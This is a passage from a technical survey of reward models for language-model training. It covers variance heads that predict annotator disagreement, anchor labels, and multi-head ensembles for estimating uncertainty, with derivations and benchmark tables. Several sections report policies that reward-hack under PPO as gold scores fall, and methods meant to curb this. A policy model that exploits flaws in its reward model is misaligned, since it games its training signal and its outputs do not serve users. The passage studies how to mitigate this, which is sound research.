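the share of all variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers' means. The Gaussian version gave 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on both together. So the variance grew when the researchers mixed two conflicting criteria, although no label identified the criterion.

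A developer can also penalise answers with a wide predicted spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored answers at a low quantile of the distribution, and *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) subtracts the standard deviation in a model for suggested queries.

A smaller variance lowers the loss when the chosen answer has the higher mean, and a larger variance lowers it when the chosen answer has the lower mean. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes the same behaviour in a closely related model. The variance head therefore learns to predict large variances where the means often get votes wrong, either because annotators disagree or because the backbone has not learned a preference they share. The same training can thus produce an output that one team interprets as disagreement and another as the model's own uncertainty.

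### Training on graded votes

The Gaussian loss uses only the winner of each comparison. MultiPref's annotators also recorded ties and how strong their preferences were, and Zhang and colleagues changed the training to use this information. Their method has four steps.

1. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. It takes the absolute value of the second head's output and adds 0.1, which keeps the standard deviation away from zero.
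2. It combines them into a distribution for the difference $D$ between a reader's two ratings, with mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and variance $s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho s_A s_B$. The correlation $\rho$ is the share of annotators who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant $\eta$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers picked the value that worked best on development data.
3. Fixed intervals turn $D$ into labels. Between $-0.5$ and 0.5, the reader declares a tie. From 0.5 to 1.5, the reader slightly prefers A, and from 1.5 upwards significantly prefers A. The same intervals with a minus sign apply to B.
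4. The loss is the KL divergence from the predicted probabilities of the five labels to the shares of annotators who gave them. The researchers first add 0.05 to each predicted probability and rescale, so that no label has probability zero.

Suppose two annotators significantly prefer A, one declares a tie and one slightly prefers B. Two models both predict a mean difference of 1, with $\eta=0$, but one predicts a standard deviation of 1 for each answer and the other predicts 0.3.

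| | A, significantly | A, slightly | Tie | B, slightly | B, significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Prediction with $s=1$ | 36% | 28% | 22% | 11% | 4% |
| Prediction with $s=0.3$ | 12% | 76% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

After the adjustment in the last step, the wide prediction has a lower loss on the graded votes (0.42) than the narrow one (1.26). Under a majority label ("A wins"), the narrow prediction would do better, because it gives A a probability of 99%, compared with 76% for the wide one.

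The correlation $\rho$ in the second step partly makes up for the covariance missing from the formula for independent ratings. Annotators tend to declare a tie between two nearly identical eulogies, so $\rho$ is high and the predicted difference between them varies little, even if both contain a joke that divides readers. But $\rho$ can't be negative, so when two eulogies contain different jokes and each camp of readers likes only one, the formula uses 0 although the true correlation is $-1$. The model also has no head for $\rho$, which comes from the votes. New answers have no votes, so Zhang and colleagues use only the means and standard deviations at test time.

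The researchers found that training was more stable with the logistic function in place of $\Phi$. The logistic function rises more slowly (0.73 at 1, where $\Phi$ gives 0.84), and the standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of 1.81, so a predicted $s$ of 1 from this model describes a wider spread than it would under the normal distribution.

### Predicting the ratings themselves

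HelpSteer2 contains each annotator's rating of each answer, so a head can learn the distribution of ratings directly. Zhang and colleagues trained a classification head with one output for each of the five ratings, again by minimising the KL divergence to the share of annotators who gave each rating. They compare expected ratings to decide which answer people prefer, and multiply the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5 to measure how divisive an answer is. The product is 0.25 if half of the readers would give a 1 and half a 5, and 0 if everyone would give a 3. It is also 0 if half would give a 2 and half a 4, so it measures only extreme splits.

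A simpler head could predict only the variance of the ratings. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compared this approach with predicting the full distribution and computing the variance from it, though for offensive text and hate speech rather than reward modelling. On a three-point scale of offensiveness, predicting the variance directly gave a mean squared error of 0.195 and a correlation of 0.389 with the observed variance. The best model that predicted the distribution had an error of 0.206 and a correlation of 0.386. Predicting the distribution was therefore only slightly less accurate, and it provides more information than the variance alone.

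The variance of annotators' labels does not show which label is more common. For yes-or-no labels with a share $p$ of yes, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 at both 20% and 80%. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses this case to argue for evaluating the predicted distribution as well as its variance. In a reward model, a good preference head shows which side is larger, but the disagreement output alone does not.

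### Finding the divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these models can identify pairs on which people significantly disagree. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen pair with such disagreement gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. For models with one score, they treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as a sign of disagreement. For the Gaussian models, they used $|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(s_A+s_B)$, where low values indicate disagreement, and tuned $\lambda$ on 500 development pairs. The test sets had 500 pairs each.

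| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | | |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 | | |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Rating regression, aggregated | | | 66.9% | 0.488 |
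| Rating regression, all ratings | | | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Gaussian, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Gaussian, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-score models all fall between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label made almost no difference. The Gaussian model with graded votes found divided pairs more often without losing accuracy. The rating classifier was best at finding them, but its accuracy was 2.5 points lower than the Gaussian model's.

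However, the single-score models do contain some information about disagreement, because an AUROC below 0.5 means that the score predicts better in reverse. If a large gap between the two answers' scores counted as the sign of disagreement, Nemotron's AUROC would be 0.600, close to the Gaussian model's 0.615 on the same data. A likely reason is that nearly identical answers get nearly identical scores and give annotators little to disagree about, while a long, formatted answer paired with a short, plain one produces a large gap and divides annotators.

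The differences between the better models are also uncertain. If significantly divided pairs are as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, each test set has between 55 and 75 such pairs, and the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.04. On HelpSteer2, the graded votes improved the Gaussian model's AUROC only from 0.573 to 0.582, a gain much smaller than the standard error. Their clear benefit was in accuracy, which rose by 11 to 13 points.

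Training on winners alone does not always ruin the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their Gaussian model judged helpfulness correctly 68.4% of the time, compared with 68.2% for ordinary training. The low accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' test may therefore depend on details of training, such as how the head keeps the standard deviation positive.

Noisy labels limit how high any of these AUROC values can go. If readers split 80 to 20 on a pair, four independent annotators will all give the same verdict with probability $0.8^4+0.2^4\approx 0.41$. Even an evenly split population produces four matching verdicts one time in eight. A perfect predictor of the population's disagreement would therefore be scored as wrong on many of these pairs. Averaging over more annotators is the only way to see how much of the gap between the measured AUROC and 1 comes from the model's errors.

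A classifier with an AUROC of 0.648 is too inaccurate for deciding about single pairs, but it can help sort a large collection. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests on which a language model grades the answers. They averaged the divisiveness of five chatbots' answers to each prompt and read the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of them, the chatbots differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the grading model favoured the compliant answer every time. Of the 50 prompts, 8 were ambiguous. One chatbot asked for clarification in 6 of these, and it lost in 5. The disagreement head thus helped reveal a bias in the grader that average scores would have hidden.

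### Why votes alone do not fix the variance

Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number $c$. The Gaussian probability becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\mu_A-c\mu_B}{\sqrt{c^2s_A^2+c^2s_B^2}}\right)
=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c(\mu_A-\mu_B)}{c\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)
=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

Doubling the means and standard deviations together doesn't change the predicted vote shares. If responses A and B have mean rewards of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, A wins 76% of the votes. If the means are 2 and 0 and the standard deviations are 2, A still wins 76%. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so no number of votes can show which set of values is right. Statisticians call such values non-identifiable. Fang and colleagues state this as a proposition, along with the familiar fact that adding a constant to every mean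 also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In reward modelling the problem is worse, because each prompt has its own unknown scale. People compare answers to the same prompt, so using a different $c$ for every prompt also leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A model could predict large variances for every poem and small ones for every legal letter, or the reverse, and fit the votes equally well. A search for divisive prompts has to compare predicted variances between prompts, so its results depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. The $r^2$ of Siththaranjan and colleagues is unaffected by rescaling everything by one $c$, but it has a similar weakness. If it is calculated over answers to many prompts, adding a constant to the means for one prompt changes $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$ without changing any of the probabilities.

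For a single pair, votes reveal even less. The 60/40 split on the two eulogies implies that

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}=\Phi^{-1}(0.6)\approx 0.253.$$

Standard deviations of 1 with a mean difference of 0.358 satisfy this, as do standard deviations of 0.1 with a mean difference of 0.036. The first solution resembles the joke that divides the readers, and the second resembles the two nearly identical texts.

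Votes can reveal relative variances if the same answer is compared with several others. Suppose two answers both have a mean of 0, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 0.5. Against a poor answer with a mean of $-2$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, the first wins 83% of the votes and the second 99.8%. A divisive answer loses to bad answers and beats good ones more often than a less divisive answer with the same mean. Votes on all ten pairs of five answers to one prompt give ten equations for eight unknowns (five means and five standard deviations, less the free constant and the free scale), which can be enough. But an answer typically appears in just one comparison, so the network has to pool evidence from answers that it represents similarly.

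Graded votes fix the scale, because the limits of 0.5 and 1.5 in the method of Zhang and colleagues stay the same when the model multiplies its outputs. In the example with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, independent ratings lead to a tie 22% of the time. Doubling all four numbers lowers this to 11%, while A's chance of having the higher rating stays at 76%. Two limits are enough to solve for both the mean and the standard deviation of the difference between a pair's ratings, but not for how much of that spread comes from A and how much from B. The limits also work only if annotators mean roughly the same thing by a slight preference.

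### Two anchor labels for each answer

Fang and colleagues apply the same idea to single answers. Besides votes on pairs, they assume that each answer in a second dataset has two yes-or-no labels: whether its rating reaches a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it reaches a higher threshold $\tau_2$. They call these labels anchors. Under the Gaussian model, the probability that a rating reaches threshold $k$ is

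$$q_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Writing $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ turns this into two linear equations, $\mu-\tau_1=s z_1$ and $\mu-\tau_2=s z_2$. Subtracting the second from the first removes $\mu$ and leaves

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s z_1.$$

Let the thresholds be $-1$ and 1, and suppose that 97.7% of readers rate an answer above $-1$ and 84.1% rate it above 1. Then $z_1=2$ and $z_2=1$, so

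$$s=\frac{1-(-1)}{2-1}=2,\qquad \mu=-1+2\times 2=3.$$

The second threshold gives the same mean, $1+2\times1=3$. Doubling both outputs would now change the anchor probabilities, so the free scale is gone.

The solution can be sensitive to small errors in the labels. If 99.9% of readers had rated the answer above $-1$, instead of 97.7%, $z_1$ would be about 3, the mean would be 2, and the standard deviation would halve to 1. Fang and colleagues point out that extreme thresholds carry little information for this reason, and that thresholds close together make the two labels nearly redundant. They set theirs at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in the training data.

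The training objective adds an anchor loss to the loss on the votes:

$$L=L_{\text{votes}}+\lambda L_{\text{anchors}}.$$

The vote loss uses soft labels, which are the share of annotators who preferred an answer. The anchor loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed outcome (below both thresholds, between them or above both). For the example answer, the model assigns these outcomes probabilities of 2.3%, 13.6% and 84.1%. In the experiments with language models, $\lambda$ was 0.1. Fang and colleagues also prove a bound on the errors in the mean and in the logarithm of the standard deviation. How fast the bound shrinks depends on the smaller of the two datasets, so a huge number of votes cannot make up for very few anchors.

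They first tested the method on artificial data with known means and standard deviations, drawing the anchor labels from the same random ratings as the theory assumes. The model with anchors recovered both the means and the standard deviations. It still outperformed the plain Gaussian model even when they corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

### Where the anchors come from

Existing preference datasets rarely have such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated three sets with other models. One set came from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The other two came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rated every answer on six properties such as factual correctness and completeness. The researchers combined the six ratings into a weighted sum and compared it with the thresholds to produce the anchor labels.

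This departs from the theory, whose proof assumes that an anchor records whether a randomly drawn reader's rating reaches the threshold. Under that assumption, a divisive answer would sometimes get a yes and sometimes a no. A Skywork score does not vary between readers, so the same text always gets the same label, whether people love the answer, hate it or are split. If the new model could predict that score perfectly, the anchor loss alone would push the standard deviation towards zero for eulogies with and without jokes alike. Any spread that the anchor loss supports comes from the model's imprecision in predicting Skywork's score.

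The votes still contain human disagreement, and the joint objective balances the two. This gives the variance a definite scale but does not guarantee that it measures how much people disagree. Fang and colleagues weaken the connection further by discarding pairs with equal support for both answers, which include the most evenly divided ones. One of their four datasets, PersonalLLM, uses ten reward models in place of annotators, so it contains no human votes.

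### What the anchors improved

Fang and colleagues trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. They report accuracy and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. The results for the largest models follow.

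| Training data and method | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiPref** | | | | |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 0.203 | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 0.244 | 59.9% | 0.275 |
| Gaussian without anchors | 78.3% | 0.178 | 60.9% | 0.233 |
| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 0.151 | 61.3% | 0.228 |
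| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 80.7% | 0.164 | 60.5% | 0.232 |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.1% | 0.158 | 61.0% | 0.230 |
| **HelpSteer2** | | | | |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 87.1% | 0.130 | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 85.1% | 0.141 | 60.0% | 0.235 |
| Gaussian without anchors | 88.2% | 0.119 | 60.4% | 0.247 |
| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 88.0% | 0.129 | 61.5% | 0.230 |
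| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 88.8% | 0.117 | 61.8% | 0.234 |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 87.6% | 0.132 | 61.3% | 0.229 |

For models trained on MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench by 2 to 5 points. For those trained on HelpSteer2, two of the three anchored models did slightly worse on RewardBench than the Gaussian model without anchors. On PPE-P, accuracy mostly changed by less than 1.5 points. The largest gains came where the baselines were weakest. A 1-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's soft labels reached 44.7% on RewardBench, worse than guessing. Skywork anchors raised the Gaussian model of that size from 48.1% to 67.0%. In tests on the smallest models, half of the anchor labels kept most of the benefit.

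Some of this gain may come from training on a stronger model's labels. The Skywork model that supplied the anchors scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than every model trained on its labels, and its coarse labels would probably improve a Bradley-Terry model too. The comparison does not include a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same anchors with a fixed spread for every answer, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the variance head.

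In a best-of-n test, Fang and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts from a 1-billion-parameter policy. Proxy reward models with 3 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref, chose among the answers, and the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM provided the gold scores. All three anchored models chose answers with higher gold scores than the baselines did, and the model with Skywork anchors did best. Ranking answers by a lower quantile of the predicted distribution raised the gold score further.

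They then trained the same policy with PPO on 20,000 prompts. The gold score stayed high throughout training with the anchored reward models, but it soon fell with the plain Gaussian model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, the usual pattern of reward hacking. These two models had done about as well as the soft-label Bradley-Terry model in best-of-n, so their weakness appeared only under stronger optimisation. A variance head without anchors evidently did not prevent reward hacking here.

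UltraRM, like any single gold model, cannot show whether the policy serves readers any better when they disagree. The experiments suggest that anchored rewards are harder to exploit, but knowledge borrowed from a strong scorer would be enough to explain this. Without anchors, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information. Anchors weakened that correlation, but that does not show whether the anchored variance identifies the pairs on which people disagree. The AUROC test of Zhang and colleagues would check this directly.

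Human anchors would bring the method closer to its theory, and HelpSteer2's individual ratings could supply them. For example, if the thresholds are 2.5 and 3.5, and 84% of annotators would give an answer at least a 3 and 50% at least a 4, then $z_1\approx1$ and $z_2=0$, which gives a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3.5. But if half of the annotators give a 1 and the other half a 5, both shares are 50%, so both $z$-values are 0 and no finite standard deviation solves the equations. The five-way classifier is the better choice for strongly divisive answers, because a normal distribution has only one peak and cannot describe two opposed groups.

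## Heads that estimate the reward model's own uncertainty

A head that predicts disagreement learns where people disagree from its training data. If a reward model was trained only on English chat, both its preference score and its predicted disagreement for a Finnish legal letter are guesses. Flagging such letters requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is the model's uncertainty due to limited training data.

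### Why a variance head does not measure ignorance

Suppose the backbone has a feature that is 1 for Finnish text and 0 for every answer in the training data. A linear variance head multiplies this feature by some weight $c$. Changing $c$ alters no prediction on the training data, so the loss is the same for every value of $c$, and $c$ stays close to its random starting value. If the head's other terms sum to zero for the Finnish letter, the variance after softplus is 3.05 when $c=3$ and 0.05 when $c=-3$.

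Scarce data can also make the predicted variance too small. For a head trained on ratings, the Gaussian loss for one rating $y$ is, apart from a constant,

$$L=\ln s+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2},$$

which is lowest at $s=|y-\mu|$. If an answer has a single rating and the model memorises it, then $\mu=y$ and the best standard deviation is zero. An answer with fifty varied ratings keeps a realistic spread, although the data say far more about it.

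Such a head learns large variances where its means predict votes incorrectly, but this doesn't help with Finnish letters because the training data contain no votes on them.

### Several preference heads on one backbone

The usual alternative is an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a side-by-side comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls ensembles the predominant approach. To save computation, some designers keep one backbone and give it $K$ preference heads. For linear heads with weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$, the mean score and the spread are

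$$\bar r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K w_k^\top h,\qquad u^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(w_k^\top h-\bar r\big)^2=h^\top C\,h,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. All the heads learn from preference labels, and none has a label for uncertainty. The hope is that training makes them agree about familiar answers and leaves them free to differ about others.

The spread of a single answer's scores can mislead because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix each head's zero point. Suppose one head scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 6 and 4. Both heads score the first answer 2 points higher, yet each answer has a spread of 1.5. Replacing $h$ with $h_A-h_B$ in the formula gives the spread of the difference between two answers to the same prompt, which is a safer measure and is zero in this example.

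A spread calculated from a few heads is also noisy. Even if the heads' scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the measured spread would typically be off by about half its average value with three heads and by about a quarter with ten. Extra linear heads add almost no computation, so a designer can use many, provided that they really differ.

### What keeps the heads different

If the backbone is frozen, linear heads trained on the same comparisons tend towards the same solution, because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in their weights and has no separate local minima. Given enough training, the heads agree in every direction of feature space that the comparisons cover. In other directions they keep their random initial weights, so they can still disagree about unfamiliar inputs, such as a letter in Finnish if the comparisons contain no Finnish.

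Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, slowly erases these leftover differences. A penalty that pulls each head towards its own initial weights preserves them. The effect is easiest to calculate for squared error and a single feature $x$. Head $k$, with initial weight $w_k^0$, minimises

$$\sum_n (y_n-w\,x_n)^2+\lambda\,(w-w_k^0)^2,$$

and the solution is

$$w_k=\frac{\sum_n x_ny_n+\lambda\,w_k^0}{\sum_n x_n^2+\lambda}.$$

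The heads differ only in the term $\lambda w_k^0$, so training shrinks the initial spread of their weights by the factor $\lambda/(\sum_n x_n^2+\lambda)$. This factor is 1 without data and falls to 0.1 when $\sum_n x_n^2$ reaches $9\lambda$, so the spread shrinks with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. Ordinary weight decay replaces $w_k^0$ with zero, so all the heads end up with the same weight. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such simple solution, but more comparisons still reduce the influence of the initial weights. The size of the resulting uncertainty is partly a matter of convention, because the designer chooses $\lambda$ and the initial spread.

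Another way to make the heads differ is to train each on different data. If five heads each get their own fifth of the comparisons, the random error of each is about $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as large as with all the data, and their disagreement reflects that larger error. This helps where data are sparse, but where there are none, the heads again differ only because of their initial weights.

Random initialisation alone makes an ensemble diverse enough for some reward models but not others. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different random seeds produced a diverse ensemble, but its networks scored trajectories, not text. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave each member of a language-model ensemble its own LoRA adapter and found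 that random initialisation did not make the ensemble good at estimating uncertainty. They suspect that the members were too alike, since each learns only an update to the same pretrained weights. One of each adapter's two matrices also starts at zero, so none of the adapters changes the model at the start of training.

Their remedy is to reward diversity during training. They stack the other matrix of every adapter into one tall matrix $M$ and try to increase

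$$\frac{\lVert M\rVert_*}{\lVert M\rVert_F},$$

where the numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take two adapters that contribute one row of length 1 each. If the rows are identical, the ratio is 1, and if they are perpendicular, it is 1.41. A similar term could separate the weights of linear heads, although different weights only help if the features give them something to disagree about.

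### Three heads against three reward models

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, ran an early test of whether heads can replace separate reward models. They attached three linear heads to a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone and trained everything with the Bradley-Terry loss, relying on initialisation and training to make the heads differ. They rewarded the policy with the lowest of the three scores, a cautious choice that penalises disagreement. For comparison, they trained policies with one ordinary reward model and with the lowest score from three separate ones. A 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores.

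With the single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell during PPO, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Using three heads largely prevented the fall and gave gold scores similar to those from the three separate models. The results are averages over three random seeds.

Sharing the backbone cut memory and scoring time to about a third. Ahmed and colleagues also trained each of the three separate models for three epochs (passes through the data), but trained the multi-headed model for only one. The separate models therefore took nine times as many epochs in total, but sharing the backbone accounts for only a factor of three.

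These experiments used small models and one dataset of fairly simple instructions. A similar gold score also does not show that the heads' disagreement identifies unfamiliar answers. Ahmed and colleagues cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who also put several linear heads on a shared backbone and found that, on summarisation, the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to the model's errors. This suggested that separate reward models might be necessary. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their own dataset has more open-ended questions.

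### Errors that every head makes

Disagreement between heads can only reveal errors that differ from head to head. Suppose each head's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two heads have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of }\bar r)=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K},\qquad \mathbb E[u^2]=(1-\rho)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

With five heads whose errors have a correlation of $\rho=0.8$, the mean score has a typical error of 0.92, but the heads' spread is only about 0.4. With a thousand heads, the typical error is 0.89 and the spread is 0.45. Adding heads averages out the independent part of the error but leaves the shared part, which the spread does not measure.

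Heads that share a backbone are likely to share errors. If the backbone gives a correct and an incorrect legal letter almost the same vector, each head scores the two letters almost equally, so no head's score reveals the mistake. Likewise, if the backbone represents Finnish letters like English ones, the heads will agree about the Finnish letters. Training the backbone does not solve this, because all the heads then use the same new features.

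*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models with separate backbones worked better when each backbone was pretrained with a different random seed. Even so, the members shared errors, so the ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. If the longer answer won most of the training comparisons, every member can learn to favour length, whatever its seed. More such comparisons would make the members agree even more closely.

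### URM and URME

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) combines predicted variances with an ensemble. The basic model, URM, has 8 billion parameters and starts from an existing reward model. A new head, trained together with the backbone, predicts a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation for each attribute rated in HelpSteer2, such as helpfulness or verbosity. The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, and the measure of aleatoric uncertainty is the sum of the predicted variances.

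URME is an ensemble of three URMs that differ in random seed, initial head weights and the order of their training data. Each member is a full reward model, so the ensemble lacks the efficiency of a shared backbone. Lou and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the largest gap between the members' rewards. They also offer a measure meant to cover both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which is the largest norm among the members' predicted covariance matrices. This second measure doesn't compare the members' scores, so three members that score an answer 0, 5 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, get the same value as three that all score it 5 with the same standard deviation.

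Lou and colleagues tested these measures on ordinary HelpSteer2 conversations and on arithmetic problems such as $713\times4104$, which stood in for unfamiliar text. The predicted variances were much larger on the arithmetic, and the three ensemble members disagreed more. So a variance head can predict higher variance on unfamiliar text, even though its loss doesn't require this.

However, the comparison makes unfamiliar inputs easy to detect. The arithmetic answers are bare numbers, so their format alone distinguishes them from the familiar examples. Lou and colleagues took the familiar examples from the training data and chose ones with consistent scores, for which a variance head should predict a small variance anyway. Comparing these examples with unfamiliar conversations on which people also agree would separate the model's ignorance from disagreement between people.

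The uncertainty was still useful in training a policy. With PPO and no penalty for uncertain answers, the trained policy beat its starting version 60.2% of the time, according to a GPT-4 judge. Penalising answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold raised this rate at all three thresholds tested, and the loosest threshold raised it most. The gain could come from avoiding unfamiliar answers or divisive ones, because the predicted variance may be high for both.

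### Fitting a sampled score

Lou and colleagues trained URM in two ways. One is maximum likelihood, which applies the Gaussian loss above to each attribute. The other draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared difference from the annotators' rating. To let gradients through the random draw, they write the score as

$$r=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

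with $\sigma$ for the predicted standard deviation. For a rating $y$, the expected loss over the random draws is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E\big[(r-y)^2\big]&=\mathbb E\big[(\mu-y+\sigma\varepsilon)^2\big]\\
&=(\mu-y)^2+2(\mu-y)\,\sigma\,\mathbb E[\varepsilon]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\varepsilon^2]\\
&=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,
\end{aligned}$$

because $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Whatever the rating and the predicted mean, the loss is lowest at $\sigma=0$.

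Disagreement between annotators does not change this. Averaging over ratings with mean $\bar y$ gives

$$(\mu-\bar y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(y)+\sigma^2,$$

and the model cannot influence the middle term. If half of the annotators give a 1 and half a 5, both training methods lead to a mean of 3, but maximum likelihood leads to a standard deviation of 2 and sampled regression to 0.

In their appendix, Lou and colleagues derive a gradient that always shrinks $\sigma$, and they report that $\sigma$ fell to about 0.01 in practice. They conclude that $\sigma$ stops describing the variance of human preferences and becomes "more of an indicator of URM's confidence and familiarity" with the input. In the appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, which introduces a related model called BRME, an overlapping team (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also argues that $\sigma$ falls with more optimisation steps and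 therefore reflects confidence.

There is a version of this argument that works. Suppose every input had its own parameter for $\ln\sigma$, and plain gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$ adjusted it. The average gradient with respect to $\ln\sigma$ is $2\sigma^2$, so each visit to the input raises $1/\sigma^2$ by about $4\eta$. After $n$ visits,

$$\frac1{\sigma^2}\approx\frac1{\sigma_0^2}+4\eta n,$$

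where $\sigma_0$ is the starting value. The precision of an average of $n$ measurements also grows in proportion to $n$, so here $\sigma$ would indeed be lower for more familiar inputs.

A second epoch over the same data would increase $1/\sigma^2$ as much as an equal amount of new data. The average gradient also does not contain $\mu$ or $y$, so $\sigma$ falls equally fast whether the predicted mean is right or badly wrong. In a real head, inputs share weights, so training on English chat can lower $\sigma$ for Finnish letters too. If the head has a constant term, reducing it lowers $\sigma$ for every input. A falling $\sigma$ is therefore not enough to show confidence. It would also have to fall less on unfamiliar text, and how much less depends on the backbone's features and on when training stops.

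Lou and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood version in their uncertainty tests, so those tests do not settle this. But sampled regression did better on RewardBench. The table gives overall scores for URMs built from two reward models.

| Model | Starting from Skywork | Starting from FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| URM with a deterministic head | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
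| URM with sampled regression | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |
| URM with maximum likelihood | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |

Lou and colleagues suggest that the random draws make the model more robust. This is plausible, since noise during training often acts as a regulariser, and it would hold even if $\sigma$ were uninformative. But the comparison is not entirely even, because for sampled regression they averaged the weights of two models trained with different seeds, which improved its score considerably, while the maximum-likelihood version is a single model.

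The best score, 92.9, also benefits from a gating layer trained on data that overlap with RewardBench. Without the gate, the four category scores average 92.6, almost the same as the starting model's 92.5. The improvement over FsfairX is much larger, at 5.5 points, and involves no gate, but 3.9 of those points come from training the deterministic head on HelpSteer2, not from modelling uncertainty.

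### BRME's five heads

The heads in BRME (Bayesian Reward Model Ensembles) share a backbone. Yan and colleagues start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and first train an ordinary reward model with a single head. They then train five heads that each output a mean and a standard deviation. They assign each comparison at random to one head, so each head gets 20% of the data.

The second stage uses sampled regression. Let $\hat p$ be the probability, according to the first-stage model, that answer A beats answer B. The loss for head $k$ is

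$$\ell_k=\Big(r_k(A)-\alpha\big(\hat p-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2+\Big(r_k(B)+\alpha\big(\hat p-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale. With $\alpha=10$ and $\hat p=0.8$, the targets are 3 for A and $-3$ for B.

This loss does not depend on which answer the annotator chose, so swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" leaves it unchanged. Both targets come from the first-stage model, so all five heads learn to imitate a single reward model. If that model overrates long answers, so do the targets for every head, and splitting the data cannot make the heads disagree about it. Their spread measures how differently they imitate the first-stage model. This could still be informative on unfamiliar text, but it does not reveal the first-stage model's mistakes.

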